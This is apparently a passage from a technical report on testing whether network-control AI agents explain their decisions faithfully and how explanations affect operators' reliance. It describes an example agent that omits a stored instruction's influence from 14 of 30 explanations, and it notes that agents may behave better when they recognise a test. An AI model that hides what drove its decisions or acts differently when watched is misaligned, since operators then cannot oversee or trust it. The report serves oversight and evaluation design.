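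The company requires the agent to pass at least 281 of the 300 cases, so that the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate lies entirely above 90%. The agent must also pass at least 27 of the 30 cases of each kind for every factor.

| Factor changed | Influential, and named | Not influential, and left out |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the cell | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Delay on video calls | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
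| Hospital in the area | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Traffic forecast | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Stored instruction | 16 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Total | 135 of 150 | 148 of 150 |

This agent passes 283 cases, which clears the overall mark, but it fails the test because it named the stored instruction in only 16 of the 30 cases where the instruction changed the decision. An operator reading its explanations would miss the instruction's influence in the other 14.

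With only 30 cases, the true disclosure rate for the stored instruction could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. An agent that just met the mark with 27 of 30 could have a true rate between 74% and 97%, and even one that scored 30 of 30 could have a failure rate of nearly 10%. With 150 influential cases and the same 90% success rate, the range would narrow to between 84% and 94%. A company should therefore use most of its extra cases to test the factors whose concealment would do the most harm.

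These ranges account only for chance in which cases the engineers picked. They also assume the cases are independent. Thirty situations from the same evening would provide much less information than 30 from different evenings.

### How a test can mislead

Changing one reading can create a situation that never occurs. If the tester sets the load to 5% but leaves the long delays and dropped calls in place, the agent may react to the contradiction. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method of altering one concept at a time produced patients whose details were medically inconsistent, so they used pairs of similar records from real datasets instead. Engineers can likewise pair recorded evenings or change linked readings together, but then they can't attribute the effect to one reading. *TimeLitmus* (2026) deals with this in road traffic forecasts by linking each change to a family of related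 evidence, such as blocked lanes or falling speeds, and checking whether the explanation cites that family.

Random variation can look like an influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness, because both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs. If an agent chose at random between two options, how often it chose each one would differ by more than 15 percentage points between two batches of 30 runs about a quarter of the time, even with identical inputs. For an agent that makes the same choice in 90% of runs, this would happen about 5% of the time. Engineers should therefore run the original situations first and set aside those in which the agent's choice varies. They should report these cases too, since no single explanation can make such an agent predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even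 a perfect predictor of one model's most likely answers would achieve a gain of only 78%, because the model sometimes answered the same question differently.

A model can also score well because it was trained for the test. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that all current measures are proxies, since nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to check them against. It compares tests that alter the text a model reads with tests that alter the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that training for one kind affects the other unevenly, so a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on both. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes a way to test the measures. Researchers can also build tasks in which the answer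 reveals the steps a model must have taken, but a measure that works on one such task may fail on another.

A network company can make it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the tests by keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly. The tests should also include a kind of change that the company has not announced, such as a note that argues against an action. The test cases should look like ordinary tickets, because an agent that recognises a test may explain itself more carefully than it does in normal operation. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised the evaluation.

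## Measuring what explanations do to operators' judgement

A faithful explanation can still lead an operator to approve a bad change, because the operator may skim it or not know enough to spot the problem. Researchers measure how explanations affect people's judgement by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their decisions with and without explanations. Most of these experiments come from outside telecom and power, and the advice usually comes from a conventional model rather than a language-model agent.

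### Reported trust and observed reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour, namely whether a person follows the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust scores do not show whether people follow the right advice. An operator who distrusts an agent may approve its proposals because there is no time to work out an alternative, and another who trusts the agent may still check everything it proposes.

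How much people say they rely on an AI system can be a fairly weak predictor of how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system's advice. People who used the system's explanations in their decisions tended to report more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence reported less.

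Explanations can also raise or lower trust without improving decisions. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) asked 139 people with security knowledge to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who saw explanations of the AI's advice reported lower trust afterwards but did not perform better. Their comments suggest they applied their own criteria and found the AI's ambiguous. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025), explanations raised trust, but accuracy was slightly lower.

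Agreement rates measure behaviour, but they are not enough either. An operator who approves everything agrees with the system 100% of the time, and so does one who carefully checks a system that happens to be right every time.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers can separate these operators by asking for a judgement before the person sees the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two shares:

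relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept after wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low self-reliance score directly measures automation bias, because it means people knew the right answer and gave it up.

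In a hypothetical example, an operator judges whether 20 planned network changes are safe, then sees an agent's assessment of each one and judges the changes again.

| Operator's first judgement | Agent's assessment | Changes | Operator's final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 9 | right on all 9 |
| wrong | right | 5 | right on 3, wrong on 2 |
| right | wrong | 4 | right on 1, wrong on 3 |
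| wrong | wrong | 2 | wrong on both |

The operator switched to correct advice in 3 of 5 cases, so relative AI reliance is 0.60. The operator kept a correct judgement in only 1 of 4 cases, so relative self-reliance is 0.25. Accuracy does not reflect either result, because the agent's advice led the operator to fix three mistakes and make three new ones. The operator was therefore right on 13 changes both before and after seeing the agent's assessments.

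An operator who always agreed with this agent would be right on 14 changes, one more than the operator in the example, but would score 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance. An operator who never changed a judgement would score 0 for AI reliance and 1 for self-reliance. A company therefore needs both measures, and it should compare operators' accuracy with the accuracy they would have reached by always agreeing with the agent.

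The measures leave out the 11 changes on which the operator and the agent agreed from the start. Both got two of these wrong, and those two could be the most dangerous, for example if both assumed that emergency calls would switch to another path during the work. An older measure counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which here gives 5 of the agent's 6 wrong assessments.

Control rooms also work differently from most experiments. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator who has to approve an agent's proposal normally sees the proposal first and may never form a separate judgement. In that case a company cannot calculate either measure and can only count how many wrong proposals the operator approves.

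### The drone-network trial

In the experiment closest to network operations, a trial from August 2026, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues asked people to check alerts about attacks on a network of drones (*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*). The alerts came from a conventional classifier built from decision trees, which used data on network traffic and the drones' movements and was right on 81% of its test data.

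The 57 participants all had some experience with AI or machine learning. The researchers divided them evenly into three groups, each with a different way of checking the classifier's verdicts:

- The control group saw only the verdict.
- The dashboard group could also open charts with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and the general effect of each input, and could change values to see how the verdict responded.
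- The chat group could ask questions in ordinary language. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, chose the right tool, ran it and summarised the result in prose.

The dashboard and the chat drew on the same evidence. The language model had no part in deciding whether there had been an attack.

All participants judged the same 20 alerts, and the software logged their decisions before and after they used their interface. The researchers picked the alerts so that the classifier was right on 14 and wrong on 6. They included wrong verdicts with high confidence and right ones with low confidence, so participants had to look at the evidence to tell which verdicts were right.

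| Average per person | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched to correct advice after an initial error | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept a correct judgement against wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but a participant who agreed with every verdict would have been right on 14 of 20 alerts, or 0.70. The group without explanations scored lower than that, so its members must have rejected more correct verdicts than wrong ones. The dashboard group averaged 14.8 correct alerts. The chat group averaged 14.2, only 0.2 more than automatic agreement would have scored, despite having access to evidence.

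Much of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from agreeing more often with a classifier that was usually right. The same habit would be harmful when the classifier was usually wrong. If it had been right on only 6 of 20 alerts, automatic agreement would have given an accuracy of 0.30. A network agent is most likely to be usually wrong during an unusual failure, when its training and stored procedures fit the situation least.

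The third row of the table should worry a network company most. It shows how often participants who had judged an alert correctly kept to that judgement when the classifier disagreed. On average, they did so 57% of the time in the control group, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chat.

People using the chat showed the lowest self-reliance, but a survey would not have revealed this. Average trust ratings were 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chat. The chat scored slightly higher for the usefulness and clarity of its explanations (4.10 against 3.90) and for how well people felt they understood the classifier (3.78 against 3.68), so a company that chose an interface by asking its staff would have picked the chat.

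Nguyen and colleagues suggest that smooth prose made the advice easier to accept, while the dashboard encouraged people to inspect the data. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings consistent with this, in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. But the drone trial did not test this reason directly, and people using the chat may instead have looked at less evidence because they saw only what they asked for.

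The trial is also small, with 19 people in each group. Each person's self-reliance score depended on at most six alerts, so scores varied widely within groups. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the gap between no explanation and chat (0.57 against 0.11) is unlikely to be chance. But chance could explain the gap between dashboard and chat (0.29 against 0.11), the difference in accuracy between those two groups, and the rise in switching to correct advice. The researchers did not compare the groups in pairs. Their test statistics for reliance are several times larger than such averages and spreads would normally produce with 57 people, so the averages are more reliable evidence than the reported significance levels.

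Participants needed experience with AI, but not with drones or security. They audited past incidents and had no live network to protect. People who run a network every day might be less likely to abandon a correct judgement, or they might not have time to form one.

### The same pattern in other experiments

Two experiments with different tasks had similar but less dramatic results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that listed important features with explanations that included examples. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only features. They also kept their own correct judgements less often than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1% and 25%. The examples seem to have made both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive.

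In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

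These results are in line with a meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). The meta-analysis found no significant difference in people's performance between AI advice with and without explanations. However, explanations help in some cases and do harm in others, which an average can hide.

The content of the explanation matters too. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared a one-sentence explanation with information about the situation, using 180 people recruited online. Both groups agreed with the system about equally often in the end, but the people given information about the situation over-relied on the system less and were better at working out when it made mistakes.

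The one-sentence explanations always supported the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, the explanation cited two or three figures that were ambiguous or even contradicted it. A language-model agent that explains its own decision is likely to cite weak evidence in the same way, since it writes the reasons to fit the decision. The comparison with the group that saw only the situation is imperfect, because that group's data came from an earlier experiment. Still, it suggests that an operator deciding whether to move phones to cell B may benefit more from seeing the load and the hospital on a map than from reading a sentence in favour of the move.

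### Security analysts

Security analysts, like network operators, watch for alarms, decide which are real, and answer for the ones they dismiss. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four kinds of explanation in a simulated security copilot, an assistant that recommends how to classify each alert. Twelve working analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

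The confidence display used bars and colours to show how likely the recommendation was to be right. The written version gave the observation, the reasoning and the conclusion in two or three sentences. The counterfactual version described what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. The hybrid showed a confidence bar first and a written reason on request.

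| Average result | Confidence | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score, out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but people were less accurate with them than with counterfactuals or the hybrid. Rajhans reports that the less experienced participants sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, while several practitioners were wary of unstructured prose. Counterfactuals took about four and a half seconds longer per alert than written reasons and felt like more work. An analyst can test a counterfactual against what they know about the network, which probably explains some of the extra time and accuracy.

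The study cannot show that any of these explanations is better than none, because it had no condition without them. It also does not report how often the copilot was wrong, so readers cannot compare 82% with what people would have scored by always agreeing. The paper's "trust calibration" is a questionnaire score that measures how much people trusted the copilot, not whether they trusted it at the right times. The last row measures behaviour but does not separate people who corrected a mistake from people who made one. With 96 judgements for each kind of explanation, the gap in accuracy between the hybrid and written reasons is about 11 alerts.

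Explanations may change what analysts look at as well as what they decide. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that security professionals' attention moved from the alert to the explanation. Their decisions to overrule the AI depended partly on how much scrutiny they expected and whether they could defend the decision later. In a control room, the same pressure could lead operators to approve changes against their own judgement, because they could cite the agent's explanation if they approved a bad change but would have only their own reasoning to cite if they rejected a good one.

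Small details of presentation can also affect operators' judgement. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that, in simulated security centres, the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed some people towards over-reliance and others towards lasting scepticism. A company that rewrites its agent's messages would therefore have to measure reliance again.

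### Operators in control rooms

An older control-room experiment, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), examined how an AI adviser affects people's grasp of the situation. In it, 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had the plant's procedures on screen. One group also had the adviser, which combined a probabilistic model of causes with a controller trained by trial and error. It named the cause of a coming fault and gave the exact setting to enter.

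People with the adviser reacted faster, recovered from the first alarm sooner and followed the expected procedure more accurately. They also reported a lower workload. Eye tracking showed that during a critical alarm they looked at the adviser's suggestions more than at the procedures. However, they scored lower on both measures of situational awareness, meaning how well they understood what the plant was doing and what would come next. The two groups brought the plant back to normal about equally well.

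The paper's abstract says that awareness increased, but its detailed results contradict this. The "overall performance" score was also lower with the adviser, but it is hard to interpret because the paper defines it once by recovery time and once by how correctly people stabilised the plant. The study compared having an adviser with not having one, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations. Among people who had the adviser, those who found its suggestions easier to understand tended to be more aware of the situation. This may mean that explanations help, or that people who understood the plant better also understood the advice better.

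If the drop in awareness is real, a company would not notice it while the adviser worked, but it would matter when the adviser failed and the operator had to take over.

Evidence from working grid operators comes mainly from TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used GridOptions, the tool that shows evidence for and against several remedies for an overloaded grid. The study was part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic control.

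The eight operators worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task without help, two needed help only with drawings of substations, and the other two asked for help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. Three of the operators then used the tool more freely and rated its usability at 91.7 and their workload at zero. Two of those three had been among the best performers, so the ratings are probably too favourable. Trust averaged a moderate 69.2 across all eight, another case where the trust people reported did not match how well they used the system.

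None of the tasks included poor advice, so the study shows that experienced operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Offering several options is meant to reduce over-reliance, and Viebahn and colleagues list testing this as future work. Such a test could start with the final step, opening the substation drawing, which operators sometimes skipped because they already knew which switches the plan would use. Skipping it saves time when the plan is what they expect, but they would miss an unexpected switching action.

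Air traffic controllers judged two agents more critically in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). The controllers watched the agents direct simulated traffic and said aloud what they thought. Neither agent was a language model. Hawk followed rules and planned one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimised the routes of many aircraft together. For a chosen aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that had influenced the agent's decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

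The display let controllers find specific faults. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another. The controllers pointed out that it was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another, they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would already have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's full plans gave the controllers more information, but they found the plans "a lot to interpret".

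Controllers trusted an agent if it worked the way a good controller would, and they lost trust when it repeated a mistake. Seeing how an agent reached a decision could therefore lower their trust, even if the decision was safe. A company should want explanations to have this effect, provided the controllers are right about the mistake. However, the controllers only watched and did not approve instructions, so the study did not measure reliance. It also does not state how many controllers took part.

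The AI4REALNET project, which says it will run until the end of March 2027, may produce more evidence. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the project has demonstrated its framework for power grids, railways and air traffic management. To be usable, the results would have to include what operators did when the AI was wrong.

### Where explanations helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two experiments with people who inspect images for a living, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, factory workers at Siemens each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap,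 which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the score.

| Average result | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to normal and abnormal images. By that measure, the AI system alone scored 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays, and people with heatmaps did slightly better on average in both cases. Factory workers spent about five seconds on each product with or without heatmaps.

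But the two groups improved for different reasons. With heatmaps, the factory workers followed correct advice more often and overruled wrong advice more often, which is appropriate reliance. The radiologists followed correct advice more often but overruled wrong advice less often. They improved overall because they agreed more with a system that was usually right. The same may have happened in the drone trial.

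The difference probably arose because the factory workers could check the heatmap at a glance. They had a picture of a faultless product next to the one they were inspecting, so if the heatmap marked a corner of the circuit board, they could see whether a component was missing there. A faint shadow on a lung is harder to judge, because the heatmap marks the area but doesn't show how that patient's lung should look. Expertise does not explain the difference, since radiologists are highly trained.

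The experiment by Cho and colleagues supports this reading. Five engineers judged whether software had correctly aligned an X-ray with a 3D scan, as image-guided surgery requires. An alignment counted as wrong if it was off by two millimetres or more. Without AI advice, the engineers were right 55% of the time, after weighting for how often each kind of case occurs. With advice they reached 71%, and with advice plus a heatmap and a statement of uncertainty, 68%. A heatmap can show which areas influenced the model, but not whether the images are two millimetres apart. With only 60 judgements in each condition, the three-point difference means little. But always agreeing with the AI would have scored 76%, so the engineers' own judgement made the results worse in both conditions with advice.

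Sleep specialists benefited when they had time to check. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief awakenings in recordings of patients' sleep. The professionals worked alone, with an AI system that gave only its results, or with one that also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it. They sometimes had the AI from the start and sometimes used it to review marks they had already made.

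Explanations helped most in the review. At the median, participants marked individual awakenings about 30% better than with the unexplained system, although with eight participants the size of the benefit is uncertain. Reviewing may work well because the specialist already has a judgement to compare with the AI's. Most participants preferred having the AI from the start because that was faster, and seven of the eight would adopt the system with minor changes or none. Kraft and colleagues also cite a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones gained nothing significant, so expertise does not always make explanations more useful.

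Operators have much more time for some decisions than for others. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed TenneT's operators at work and found that time pressure rises as uncertainty falls. A day ahead, operators have time to compare plans but do not know which lines will be overloaded. When a line fails, they know exactly what is wrong but have to act fast. Koster and colleagues propose a design for such an emergency in which the operator limits the AI to one region and gives it less than five minutes to find a remedy. The careful review that helped the sleep specialists would suit day-ahead planning far better than an emergency.

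The most useful explanations from a network agent probably name something the operator can look up in seconds, such as a load reading or the aircraft that an air traffic agent is trying to avoid. Such an explanation helps the operator judge the proposed change, but even an expert with plenty of time could not tell from it whether the stated reason was the agent's real reason, as in the Christmas market example.

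### Evidence on language-model agents

None of these experiments measured how working network operators supervise a language-model agent. The grid operators used an optimisation tool, and the air traffic controllers watched automation based on rules and optimisation. The factory workers, radiologists and sleep specialists checked image and signal classifiers. In the drone trial, a language model wrote the explanations but did not make the decisions. The nearest case is Rajhans's copilot, which used a GPT model with fixed rules to produce recommendations, but only 12 of its users were working analysts, and the users classified alerts rather than approving changes to a network.

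The wider research field has the same gap. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI system. Meanwhile, designs for control-room agents have advanced. *eGridGPT*, for example, describes a language model that would analyse procedures for grid operators, suggest actions and test them on a digital twin.

Results for classifiers may not carry over to such an agent. A classifier gives one verdict and separate software calculates the reasons for it, whereas an agent proposes several steps, gathers its own evidence and writes its own justification. A wrong proposal can therefore come with an argument that fits it well, which could make over-reliance worse than in the drone trial. But an operator who knows the network may find a faulty plan easier to recognise than a faulty label on unfamiliar data. Only a trial with operators can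 settle which effect is larger.

A single network company could run such a trial. To detect a fall in self-reliance as large as the one between no explanation and the dashboard, from 0.57 to 0.29, it would need about 45 cases in each condition where the operator was right at first and the agent was wrong. If eight operators take part and are right at first on half of the agent's wrong proposals, each needs to see about 11 wrong proposals per condition. If 30% of the proposals are wrong, as in the drone trial, each operator has to judge about 75 proposals across the two conditions, which would take a little over six hours in a simulator at five minutes per proposal. The company would need somewhat more cases than this, because decisions by the same operator resemble each other and so provide less information than decisions by different people.

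The share of wrong proposals is the hardest part of a trial to get right. Operators who find an error in every third proposal will soon become suspicious, whereas on a live network they might see one in a hundred and stop looking for errors. A trial with many errors is affordable, but it probably makes operators look more careful than they are on an ordinary shift. The company can check this by occasionally including a wrong proposal in routine simulator training, where nobody expects it, and counting how often operators approve one.

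## Writing the requirement and setting up the approval step

If a contract only requires that "the system shall be explainable", the supplier can meet it with any text the agent produces. A testable requirement must specify which decisions need an explanation, who receives it, what question it answers, how soon it must arrive and what evidence comes with it. It also needs tests of the explanation's faithfulness and of how operators use it, and a rule for what to do when no explanation arrives.

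The Greek control-room assistant illustrates the difference. Mylonas and colleagues wrote seven requirements for it and assigned each to a software mechanism. They turned the strictest into four rules, one of which is that no action with side effects runs without approval. They found no violations in the logs of 1,416 test runs and estimated, with 95% confidence, that the compliance rate was above roughly 99.8%. But they also required the assistant to integrate "seamlessly" into existing dashboards and set no threshold for this, so nobody could establish that the assistant had failed the requirement.

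### A requirement for an agent that moves capacity

Suppose an agent moves radio capacity between three network slices that share equipment. One serves ambulances, one serves a hospital, and one carries consumer video. The requirement below covers every point, but its thresholds are only examples.

| Clause | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | every proposal that moves more than 5% of a cell's capacity, or takes any from the ambulance or hospital slice; moves in one cell within an hour count as one | software matches executed moves with stored explanations |
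| Person served | the operator on duty for the radio network, trained on the agent in a simulator within the past six months | roster and training records |
| Question answered | "Why this move now, what will the other slice lose, and what has to stay true?", in at most 80 words, with the request as the agent understood it and the decisive factors from a fixed list | software checks that no part is missing; engineers read 50 a month |
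| Time limit | on screen within 10 seconds of the proposal in 99% of cases; the proposal expires after 10 minutes | timestamps |
| Evidence shown | every number comes from a tool, with source and time; readings are under a minute old; the screen includes the result of doing nothing and of one other plan | software blocks proposals that lack any of these |
| Faithfulness test | for each factor, the agent names it in at least 27 of 30 cases where changing it changed the decision, and omits it in 27 of 30 where it did not; for stored instructions and the state of the ambulance slice, the first mark is 143 of 150 | before launch and after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
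| Reliance test | in a simulator, operators reject at least 36 of 45 wrong proposals and approve at least 95 of 105 right ones | before launch, after any change to the screen, and once a year |
| No explanation | if it is late, incomplete or contradicts the decision record, software blocks the move and alerts the operator; conventional rules keep each slice at its guaranteed minimum; after three failures in an hour, the agent may only read | engineers cut off the explanations once a month in a test network |

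Some clauses block easy ways of passing. Without the rule about moves within an hour, an agent could split a 12% move into three moves of 4% and explain none of them. In the reliance test, operators who refused every proposal would catch all 45 wrong ones but fail because they approved none of the right ones.

The marks also give different levels of certainty. A score of 143 out of 150 is the lowest whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 90%. If operators reject 36 of 45 wrong proposals, their true rejection rate could be from about 66% to 89%, so a company that needs more certainty has to run a longer trial.

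The last clause is the easiest to get wrong, because blocking a move is not always safe. If the ambulance slice is already short of capacity, waiting for an explanation could delay help. Conventional software must therefore restore the guaranteed minimum by a fixed rule that needs no explanation from the agent, and must keep working when the agent fails.

An explanation that meets the third clause might read: "The request was interpreted as keeping the ambulance slice within its limits at the stadium until 22:00. The proposed change moves 10% of cell 14's capacity from consumer video to ambulances. The deciding factor was ambulance delay, which was 48 ms at 19:02, above the 30 ms limit. Consumer video will drop from about 12 to 9 Mbit/s per user. The plan assumes that the match ends by 22:00 and cell 15 stays on. Moving only 5% would leave the delay at 36 ms."

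The operator can check all of this on the screen or by phoning the stadium, except the claim that the delay was the decisive factor. That claim therefore has its own test.

### Having the operator judge first

The reliance test measures whether operators catch errors, and the design of the approval screen affects how many they catch. One option is cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic acceptance by making people think before they can go on. In the main experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

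| Average result | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage that wrong advice caused, and none of the three versions clearly beat the others. Forcing did not raise overall accuracy. Since three quarters of the advice was right, the averages imply that when the advice was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% without it.

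That five-point loss could be chance. If it is real, it could outweigh the benefit of forcing when the agent is seldom wrong. If 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, forcing would prevent about 0.2 wrong approvals per 100 proposals and cause about five wrong refusals. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did at least 25 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A wrong approval could plausibly do that much harm when the agent proposes taking capacity from the ambulance slice, but not when it proposes moving capacity between two consumer services.

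Forcing does not always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The methods were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A company cannot assume that forcing will work on its night shift just because it worked on volunteers in a study.

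The wording of the question also seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing on multi-step plans, the kind of output an agent produces. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before they could accept a draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Asking both questions brought no further benefit, though participants considered the "what if" question more helpful.

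By contrast, *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) found that neither AI-written questions nor asking people to enter their own confidence significantly improved accuracy in a diabetes meal-planning experiment. With only 18 people in each of six groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Showing the AI's confidence did improve accuracy. For a network agent, the uncertainty on the screen should come from something measurable, such as the forecaster's past errors at that time of day, not from the language model.

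On this evidence, operators should decide whether to act before seeing the proposal only where a wrong approval could endanger people. The screen would first show the state of the slices and ask whether to act. It would then show the proposal and ask, "Which assumption would make this unsafe if it were false?" If this adds a minute to each of 24 reviews an hour, it takes 24 minutes of operators' time every hour.

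### What else belongs on the screen

Grid operators already look for raw evidence before they act. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched eight operators at TenneT over two half-shifts. In one incident, the load on a line rose to 110% and then 120% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator isolated part of the grid as a stopgap, asked producers to cut output, and then compared the forecast with live measurements. A plant that had declared an output of zero was producing 70 megawatts. An agent working from the forecast could have written a convincing account of the wrong cause, but the operator could have seen the contradiction if the live reading had been shown beside it.

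Operators have no time for such investigation while a line is overloaded. Koster found that they sometimes watched only the most informative measure, a bar chart of line loadings. The screen should therefore first show the few readings most important to the decision and keep the rest one click away. In Rajhans's security study, analysts described a display of this kind as "layered, not overwhelming". But people may stop at the first layer. When the display showed only confidence levels, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details.

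The proposal should describe effects rather than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files. In 31 of them, the approval request did not give users enough information to decide. For example, a short command to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Similarly, a network operator needs to know that a change will slow consumer video by a quarter, and a line of router configuration does not show that.

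Operators also need an option besides approving or rejecting an action as proposed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents let users either confirm an action or take back control and change its parameters or add context. An operator could approve a move of 7% where the agent had proposed 10%, provided the software repeats its checks on the new figure.

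Requiring a written reason for approval has less evidence behind it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends short prompts at high-stakes moments, but it is a position paper and does not test them. A company that tries this should ask for a reason whether the operator approves or refuses, because requiring one only for refusals would make approval easier than refusal. Free text is better than a list of ready-made reasons, since operators can click the first item without reading it.

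### GridOptions: a choice of plans

In TenneT's control room, operators use GridOptions to choose between plans for part of the Dutch high-voltage grid. The tool uses an optimiser, not a language model. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in an area where new solar parks strain the lines. Each evening, operators look for hours the next day when a line would be overloaded. The tool suggests ways to relieve it by changing how lines connect inside the substations, which costs far less than paying power plants to change their output.

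To find these plans, the software first calculates the line loads for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every time step, both in normal operation and after the loss of any single component. It then looks for the daily schedule with the lowest total cost:

C = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ · cₖ(t)

Here cₖ(t) is the cost at time *t* under objective *k*, and wₖ is the weight of that objective. The five objectives are low loads in normal operation, low loads after a failure, few switching times, few substations split in two, and little switching at each change. No set of weights is correct for everyone, so the software tries many sets and gets a different best schedule for each. It groups similar schedules and keeps the best few from each group, about 20 to 30 a day.

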